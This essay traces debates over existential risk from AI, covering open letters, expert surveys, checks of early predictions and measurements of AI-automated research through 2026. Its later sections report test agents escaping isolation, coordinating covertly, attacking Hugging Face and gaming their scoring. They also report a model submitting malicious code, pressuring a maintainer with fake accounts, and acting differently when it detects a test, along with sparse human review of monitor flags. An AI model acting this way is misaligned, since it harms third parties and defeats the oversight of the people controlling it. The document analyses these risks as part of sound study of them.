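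Alexander thought that sceptics and believers mostly agreed, since both wanted a few bright people to work on the problem, without panic or bans. LeCun, one of the most vocal sceptics, had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger deserved thought and precautions. Alexander's account fairly described what people were asking for in 2015, but it understated the disagreement about a sudden takeoff. He admitted that this disagreement was serious, because people who expect a sudden takeoff can't wait for the problem to appear before working on it.

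Some enthusiasts for the Singularity didn't want the new allies. A blogger who wrote as Singularity Utopia coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for what the blogger considered an irrational fear of intelligent machines. But Hawking had said only that AI *could* end the human race, and someone would have to find a mistaken step in his reasoning to show that this was a fallacy. A commentary printed with the 2012 edition of the AAAI report (Horvitz and Selman, 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*) expressed a gentler version of the same optimism. The commentator saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would take up the subject over time, "mostly for happy reasons". More people did, but in 2015 many of them took it up because they were worried.

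The newcomers soon had more money and prestige than the people who had started the field. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The largest award in Musk's programme, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge. The grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the problem, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Companies were also becoming involved. DeepMind's founders had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling to Google. MIRI kept working on its own mathematics, but from then on universities and companies employed most people working on AI safety.

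### Why Joy got letters and Musk's programme got applicants

Bill Joy was also famous, and his essay had filled a magazine's letters page, but it produced no comparable research programme on AI. Fame can't explain the difference, since Hawking's 2001 warning had led to little except an argument about whether newspapers had misquoted him.

In 2000, a sceptic could point out that computers were hopeless at seeing and talking. By 2014, they were recognising objects in photographs, and Google had just paid about $500 million for DeepMind, whose founders openly intended to build human-level AI. Selman, who had chaired the panel that saw no urgency, gave such progress as the main reason his colleagues had changed their minds.

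The request had also changed. Joy asked scientists to stop some of their work and never said exactly which. The 2015 letter asked them to do additional work that many of them already found interesting, and somebody was offering to pay for it. Dietterich could accept a grant to make AI more cautious without giving up anything. AAAI, a society of AI researchers, printed the text in its magazine as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). It is hard to imagine such a society printing a call to relinquish AI.

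Who was asking also mattered. Joy was a software engineer writing about three fields at once, whereas Russell had taught AI to a generation of students through his textbook. Musk said the researchers' agreement moved him to give the money. He had already been alarmed for months, so the letter probably didn't persuade him of the danger, but it gave him a list of respectable people to fund.

The movement deserves some of the credit for its earlier work. Bostrom had been discussing superintelligence since his days on the Extropians list. Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute, helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre. MIRI had technical problems ready for the agenda. In 2000, Yudkowsky was trying to build a superintelligence as fast as he could, and a donor who took Joy's warning seriously would have had trouble finding anyone else to fund.

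Funding was still small, with Musk's whole programme costing about a fiftieth of what Google had paid for DeepMind. The letter did not require companies to slow down, even if their researchers had signed it.

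## How do scientists divide over the danger now?

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter asked AI researchers to do more safety work but didn't ask anyone to stop. In March 2023 the institute published another letter, calling on every AI laboratory to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and eventually tens of thousands of others signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

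Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and refused to sign. He wrote in *Time* that six months was far too short for knowledge of how to control AI to catch up with what AI could do. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to bomb data centres that broke the ban if necessary. He had signed the same letter as the scientists in 2015, but by 2023 his position was further from theirs, even though many of them had moved towards him.

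### Two godfathers out of three

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and newspapers call them the godfathers of AI. All three had signed the mild 2015 letter. Hinton and Bengio began warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun did not.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at seventy-five, so that he could talk about the danger without worrying about the effect on the company. He had become alarmed after comparing neural networks with the brain. A person can pass on knowledge only by talking, writing or demonstrating, which is slow. A thousand copies of a neural network can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. Ray Kurzweil had listed the same advantage in 2001. After decades of trying to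 understand how brains learn, Hinton now suspected that the machines had the better method.

Bengio had assumed that human-level AI was many decades away, but in the months after ChatGPT appeared he cut his estimate to between five and twenty years. That year he also gave a 20 percent chance that it "turns out catastrophic", in a remark quoted in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Hinton and Bengio relied on no new argument, since I. J. Good and Yudkowsky had made the important ones long before. Scientists could reasonably answer those arguments, as Andrew Ng did in 2015, by saying there would be plenty of time later, but Hinton and Bengio no longer believed that.

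On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, whom *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the three most cited AI researchers in history. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but LeCun did not. The 2015 letter had attracted nearly everyone partly because it left out extinction. The 2023 statement addressed only extinction but proposed no remedy, which helps explain why people building the technology could sign it.

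The Future of Life Institute's next statement, released on 22 October 2025, did name one. The statement, quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until building it has "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Some researchers at the leading AI companies also signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 sentence, did not.

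An executive who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone can still believe that his own company should build it first, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. The statement also has a problem, because scientists usually agree that something is safe after testing it, and nobody could test a superintelligence while it was illegal to make one. Perhaps a proof or experiments on weaker systems would be enough, but the thirty-word statement doesn't specify this.

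### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say in 2026

The subject became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people at the AI companies sincerely believed the technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, more or less confirmed this in a post that put the chance above 10 percent and said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes the post in *The problem with P(doom)*, whose title refers to the probability of doom. He complains that people who find there are too many considerations to weigh simply make up a number.

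Hinton's own estimate varies between reports. He has usually said 10 to 20 percent, the range given by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50 percent, and he has explained that this is his private impression but that he lowers it because colleagues he respects disagree. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, he called 10 percent a fairly reasonable guess, said nobody knew how to make a good one, and thought it would be silly to say only 1 percent, according to a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026). Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, attributed a figure of 1 percent to him. He may have been answering a narrower question, or he may have been mistranslated, as Stephen Hawking was in 2001. He may also not be firmly committed to any figure, since he thinks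 nobody knows how to estimate the risk well.

He told *Newsnight* that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that month that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his figure was "not grounded on science". Huang was right that the figure doesn't come from data, and Hinton has made at least one famously bad prediction. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hinton replied to Huang that if someone told you a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on it. That is a good answer to anyone who accepts the 10 percent, but it isn't evidence for the number. Huang, who has a financial interest in selling AI chips, didn't give a basis for a lower one.

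Geoffrey Hinton fears that a machine with an innocent goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as he says in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Arthur Samuel had conceded in 1960 that a machine could have intentions derived from its programmer's, but thought this harmless. Hinton also expects a smaller disaster first. In Booth (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he warned of a large incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. People would survive that, and might then regulate AI more strictly, as they did with nuclear power after its accidents.

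Bengio gave a more detailed explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026). Companies first train a model to imitate what people write. People write in pursuit of goals, including staying alive, so the model picks up those patterns. The companies then train it by trial and error, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some rewards depend on approval from human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. Finally, staying in operation and gaining control are convergent subgoals of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2001, so a system that searches for ways to reach its goals may seek both even if no one asked for them. Larger models that are trained for longer are better at this search, so Bengio expects that the misbehaviour could become more severe as ability grows.

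Bengio applies Yudkowsky's argument to existing systems but does not share his despair. He thinks different training and better governance could correct the problem, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky proposed much the same idea in 2012 as "tool" AI, and it still faces the objection that somebody else can build an agent. Bengio seems to recognise this, since he also wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). On 13 October, as Constantin reported, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists who want an international organisation to decide how companies must confine models capable of hacking, and to keep a record of escapes. This was a much smaller request than the prohibition they had called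 for a year earlier, and would be much easier to carry out.

LeCun, who has left Meta to start AMI Labs, says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he isn't worried about extinction "at all". When Forlini asked about OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test that summer and attacked another company, he answered, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain them. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but the agents' obedience isn't very comforting, because a machine that does what its owners ask and attacks a stranger's computers along the way is the kind Norbert Wiener warned about.

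LeCun made a better argument in Seoul on 12 October, the Korean site iNews24 reported (Park, 2026). He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so an all-powerful machine cannot suddenly appear and rule us. Robin Hanson had argued something similar in 2008, and if they are right, people will have time to notice mistakes and correct them. LeCun also said that with suitable standards AI would be safer than building jets. Jets are very safe now because engineers and regulators investigated decades of crashes, which would be hard to do with AI if the first serious accident is one we can't recover from.

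Other sceptics object more to the talk of extinction than to the worry about AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence was a science-fiction term and that the dominance of discussion about it was very harmful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he argues that fantasies about the end of the world have made AI's real harms worse.

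### How much depends on the question

Scientists who give television interviews don't represent scientists as a whole. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts made the largest attempt at a more representative sample by surveying 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. They gave different respondents different versions of the question about extinction. The table shows the answers, along with those from two later uses of almost the same question.

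| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | Median 10% |
| Others again | AI causes it within 100 years | Median 5% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | As in the first row, with a few words added | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
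| 241 language models, 2026 | As in the first row | About 10% |

In the second row, researchers asked only about losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as the median for all the ways AI could destroy us. This is strange, because losing control is one of those ways and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Psychologists have long known that a specific story seems more probable than a general one because it is easier to picture. The same survey produced a larger discrepancy about dates. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when they were asked about automating every occupation. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

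Most of the researchers gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones, so the mean in the first row, 16 percent, is well above the median, 5 percent. Both are accurate summaries of what AI researchers said. A third summary sounds more alarming, with between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, giving at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

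About 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. If one invited researcher in five was seriously worried, and worried researchers were twice as likely to reply (25 percent against 12.5), the overall response rate would be 15 percent, but a third of the replies would come from worried people. The organisers offered to pay respondents, which should have brought in some who didn't care about the subject, but nobody knows how far this corrected the problem. The effect can be large, as in the Harvard figures, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to self-selection, since people who spend an evening hearing about extinction are likely to be worried already.

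In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 survey as its standard of comparison, although the survey's respondents had answered before most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026. Kauk put the question to models from 33 developers. He warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect training data that includes the published polls.

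These numbers would be hard to compare even with a perfect sample, because "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also points out that nobody has a standard method for calculating its probability.

### Does knowing more make people worry more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to the field's main arguments. They fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for convergent subgoals such as self-preservation. Yudkowsky's warnings and Nick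 Bostrom's book both rest on this idea. The experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned.

Field suggests that safety advocates should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That can't hurt, and it is embarrassing that so many AI experts hadn't met an argument this old. But his result doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry about AI read more about it than people who find the subject silly, just as people who believe in astrology probably know more of its vocabulary.

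A direct test would have informed people on both sides study each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran such a test in April and May 2023. Its tournament the year before had compared experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the new project, which brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. The worried participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, argued, and looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement.

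Hearing the other side's arguments hardly changed anyone's mind. At the end, the worried group still gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent, a ratio of more than 150 to one. So ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the disagreement, at least among people like these.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers used the participants' statements about how each answer would change their views to calculate that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the two sides by about one percentage point. Both sides therefore expected to keep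 disagreeing even after seeing the evidence they considered most relevant.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40. The sceptics therefore accepted that machines could eventually do great harm. But they expected change to come slowly enough for people to adapt, and thought that predicting the end of the world within a lifetime required extraordinary evidence. The worried participants thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to build something more intelligent than people. The sceptics can point to the many past predictions of the end of the world, all of them wrong, and the worried group to the many species that fared badly after a more intelligent one arrived.

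*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, studied 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The sample therefore can't show how common either view is, but it can help explain why the argument persists. Rosenberg presents the study as a lesson in the limits of this kind of exercise.

### Endorsing the book without believing the title

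Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claimed near-certainty in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade. The geneticist George Church and the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke also recommended it, though Bernanke praised it as an account of risks that advanced AI *could* pose, which is a weaker claim than the title's.

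Some reviewers with a scientific background were scathing. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned writer, argued in *The Atlantic* that the book made a poor case and that such talk distracts people from what AI companies are doing now. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron found the book very readable but its argument fatally flawed, and thought the world had more urgent problems, such as climate change. Ben Goertzel gave a more technical reply.

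Few scientists seem to have accepted the book's odds. The typical researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent, and Hinton's highest figure is around 50 percent. But five weeks after the book was published, Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is roughly the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. A person can reasonably want a prohibition without thinking disaster is certain, because with eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

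### A position that fits neither camp

The position of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor has become harder to classify. In April 2025, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it like a separate species. In November 2026 they announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on how far it can improve itself, which was Good's question. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the technology.

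Kapoor and his colleagues chart how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between an invention and its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously and assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. Others treat today's institutions as fixed and try to slow the technology down, according to a summary by the consultant Mark Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. Kapoor and his colleagues want to take both seriously and reform the institutions. Their example is medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need five years to discover a drug and seven to test it on patients. An AI that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the total from twelve years to seven and a half. Even instant discovery would save only another six months, so redesigning the trials would be more useful.

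This is a strong reply to people who expect a century of progress in a few years, and it is a more developed form of what John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid told Bill Joy in 2000. It is a weaker reason not to fear catastrophe, because the obstacles that delay the benefits of AI may do little to delay the worst harms. A company has to test a new drug before selling it, but someone could release a new virus without any testing, and a machine could break into a computer network without the owner's approval.

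Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, the effort to give AI the right goals, but they consider resilience the most neglected. It would help with a cyberattack or an epidemic, whoever or whatever caused it, and people could work on it without agreeing on P(doom). It would help much less against the machine that Yudkowsky fears, which would leave nobody to recover. Hospitals, power companies and governments would also have to build most of these defences, and Kapoor and colleagues say the slow pace of such institutions is already holding everything else up.

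## Which of the early predictions have held up by 2026?

Many of the people in this history made predictions that can be checked, even if scientists never agree on the odds of catastrophe. They gave dates, described how machines would go wrong, and said which remedies would work.

### Late, early or not yet due

As of December 2026, no machine meets Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, though in a few fields machines may already be smarter than the best people. People used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that month Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". AI does less well at ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. In October 2025 the best agent did 2.5 percent of them at least as well as a human professional,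 and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Because AI can help prove a conjecture that had stood for 167 years but still fall short of human professionals on more than half of these projects, it is hard to say whether "human-level" AI, the subject of most of the forecasts, has arrived.

I. J. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine, first 1978 and then the end of the twentieth century, were both wrong. He was also wrong in 1959 when he guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. Hundreds of millions of people have found uses for chatbots that were far from ultraintelligent.

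People who planned to build advanced AI themselves were no better at predicting when it would arrive. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to have AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. In a 2007 talk, Ben Goertzel promised a positive Singularity in nine years, but only "if we really, really try", a condition that makes his prediction hard to disprove.

Vernor Vinge's forecast has held up better. His thirty-year deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, but his range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. He also wrote that one sign the Singularity was not coming would be computer hardware ceasing to improve in the early 2000s because it had become too complex to design. Single processors did stop getting much faster around then, but chip makers switched to doing many calculations at once, which suits neural networks very well.

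Peter Voss's figure of "5 to 30 years", from the Foresight Institute programme of May 2000, covers the same period as Vinge's range. Voss offered it as an assumption for a discussion, so he deserves a little less credit if it comes true. A 25-year range is also much more likely to be right than a single date.

In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted that the human brain would be reverse-engineered by 2031, which will probably prove wrong. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map of the wiring doesn't explain how the brain works.

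Kurzweil's other date, 2029 for human-level AI, looks much stronger. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would by then pass a demanding version of the Turing test, with two-hour interviews. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much easier version in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a character. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain, but they got this far by training networks on text, so he will have been wrong about the method even if he wins the bet.

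The latest predicted date is attributed to Marvin Minsky, though it may not be his. In May 2000 Robin Hanson answered an email from Phil Osborn, who remembered Minsky saying on public television that real AI would come in about 2073. Hanson wondered how Minsky had calculated such a specific year. That year is still 47 years away, but the prediction now looks far too late.

Hans Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040, so his date is still open too, but he got the order of events wrong. He thought robots would start with household chores, perhaps by 2010, then progress through the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before reasoning like people. Instead, machines learned to prove theorems before robots that could scrub a bathroom became common in homes.

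The sceptics have a mixed record as well. The AI researchers who answered Oren Etzioni's survey in March 2016 were right not to expect superintelligence within ten years. Rodney Brooks thought in 2014 that AI with the intentionality of a lizard would take thirty years and spectacular luck. That prediction is hard to judge because nobody has agreed on how to measure lizard-level intentionality. His advice not to worry for a few hundred years has aged badly, at least in the sense that many of his colleagues now worry.

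### Has the explosion started?

Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines do the work of designing better machines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates how much of this work the company's model Claude does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude studied how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over that work, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

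According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. That month, more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at once.

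The share of the work that AI does is different from the gain in speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the gain in speed. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, the pace could be as low as 1.1 times the earlier one or as high as 2.9 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's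 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
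2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and the computers available for experiments grow no faster, the researchers' output has to rise by the square of that number, so between four and nine times.
3. The faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement higher, to maybe ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close.

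This is the feedback loop that Good described, but so far it falls short of an explosion. People still direct and supervise the research, and we can't tell from a single doubling whether another will follow. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it instead reaches two, four and eight times the old rate in successive years, they will bring fourteen. The measurements from October 2026 fit both cases. Cotra's third step is a reason to expect the slower one, because AI would have to help more and more just to keep the pace at twice the old rate. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time.

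When Anthropic described the loop in a June report, Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware, because the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. He was right that humans were directing the work, and they still are. The report didn't break down how much progress came from the loop and how much from extra computing power. METR attempted a breakdown, and its estimate of 80 percent makes the loop harder to dismiss.

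The same figures bear on the 2008 debate about takeoff. Several companies can build powerful AI, and they have improved it in public for years, much as Hanson expected. But what Yudkowsky called recursivity, in which a competitor's output feeds back into its own work, is now large enough to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

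### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a set of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to both METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the investigation. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score them.

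Like Norbert Wiener's war machine, these agents put the scoring ahead of the test's purpose. I. J. Good also deserves some credit for imagining that an American and a Russian machine might join forces. Most early writers worried about one very powerful machine, and few considered many weaker ones cooperating. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some sacrificed themselves for the group.

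The other incident that month happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz called the Hugging Face attack "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. That is true of the general pattern, but the details are weaker evidence for a takeover, because in both cases people had assigned the machines hacking tasks, and the British institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards. An assistant that books flights works under conditions much less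 likely to lead to an attack. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling software "rogue" treats it like a person and hides the important issues. That is a fair criticism of the word, but it doesn't undercut Wiener's warning, which didn't depend on machines rebelling.

Wiener also worried that machines would act faster than people could notice. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for closer inspection every week and passes the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000, to a human. The company therefore depends on software to decide which records a person reviews.

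The incidents also support a hope that Yudkowsky held in 2001 and later gave up, that programmers would see harmless mistakes before dangerous ones. Programmers have now seen some fairly harmless mistakes, but nobody knows whether a much more capable machine would make harmless mistakes first.

### The machine that knew better

In the same Foresight programme that carried Voss's range of dates, Josh Hall observed that people thought they understood language and were still "having a devil of a time programming it". He asked how they could hope to program morality, which they didn't understand. He was right that nobody would manage to write either one as a set of rules. Almost nobody foresaw that companies would train networks on enormous amounts of human writing, and that the networks would gain a good knowledge of what people value as they learned language.

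Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how hard he thought it was to specify a wish completely. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks a wish-granting device to get her far away from it. The device blows up the building and hurls her body clear. The man could add that she has to be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and he could go on adding conditions forever. A current chatbot needs none of these conditions to interpret his request as a wish to have his mother back safe, without harm to anyone else.

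Matthew Barnett (2023), an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change people's minds about the early writings. His case went roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI treated it as a major difficulty to specify human values, meaning to produce something that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does.
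2. GPT-4 can do this. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether people would want it.
3. People can read its answers, and can use them to judge what another machine proposes to do.
4. A large part of the problem is therefore easier than MIRI expected, and MIRI should say so.

Barnett didn't claim that this solved alignment. He also didn't accuse MIRI of having believed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

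Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a powerful AI to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already made this distinction in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, so the answer was not invented after GPT-4.

Both men have a good case, because they are talking about different parts of the early writings. The reply is right about motivation but less convincing about timing. In Yudkowsky's dispute with Bill Hibbard over smiling faces, part of the danger was that programmers would discover the machine's mistake too late to correct it. The early writings didn't anticipate that machines would come to understand people while the machines were still weak and people could retrain them. This is good news, because if that understanding had come only with superintelligence, it would have been too late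 to be much use in training them.

How much the knowledge helps depends on how hard another machine searches for mistakes in it. Suppose a model that evaluates plans mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who tests it with ten harmful plans will probably see no mistakes, but a machine that tries a million will find about a hundred that the model approves.

The British institute's investigation is the clearest evidence that a machine can recognize an action as harmful and still take it. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it's hard to tell how much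 of the improvement would hold outside a test.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test built from fictional dilemmas. When they instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the scores improved but the models did no better in separate audits. These results fit Yudkowsky's idea, from the 2001 design he later disowned, that a machine should learn the reasons behind people's judgments as well as the judgments. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

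### Fourteen days

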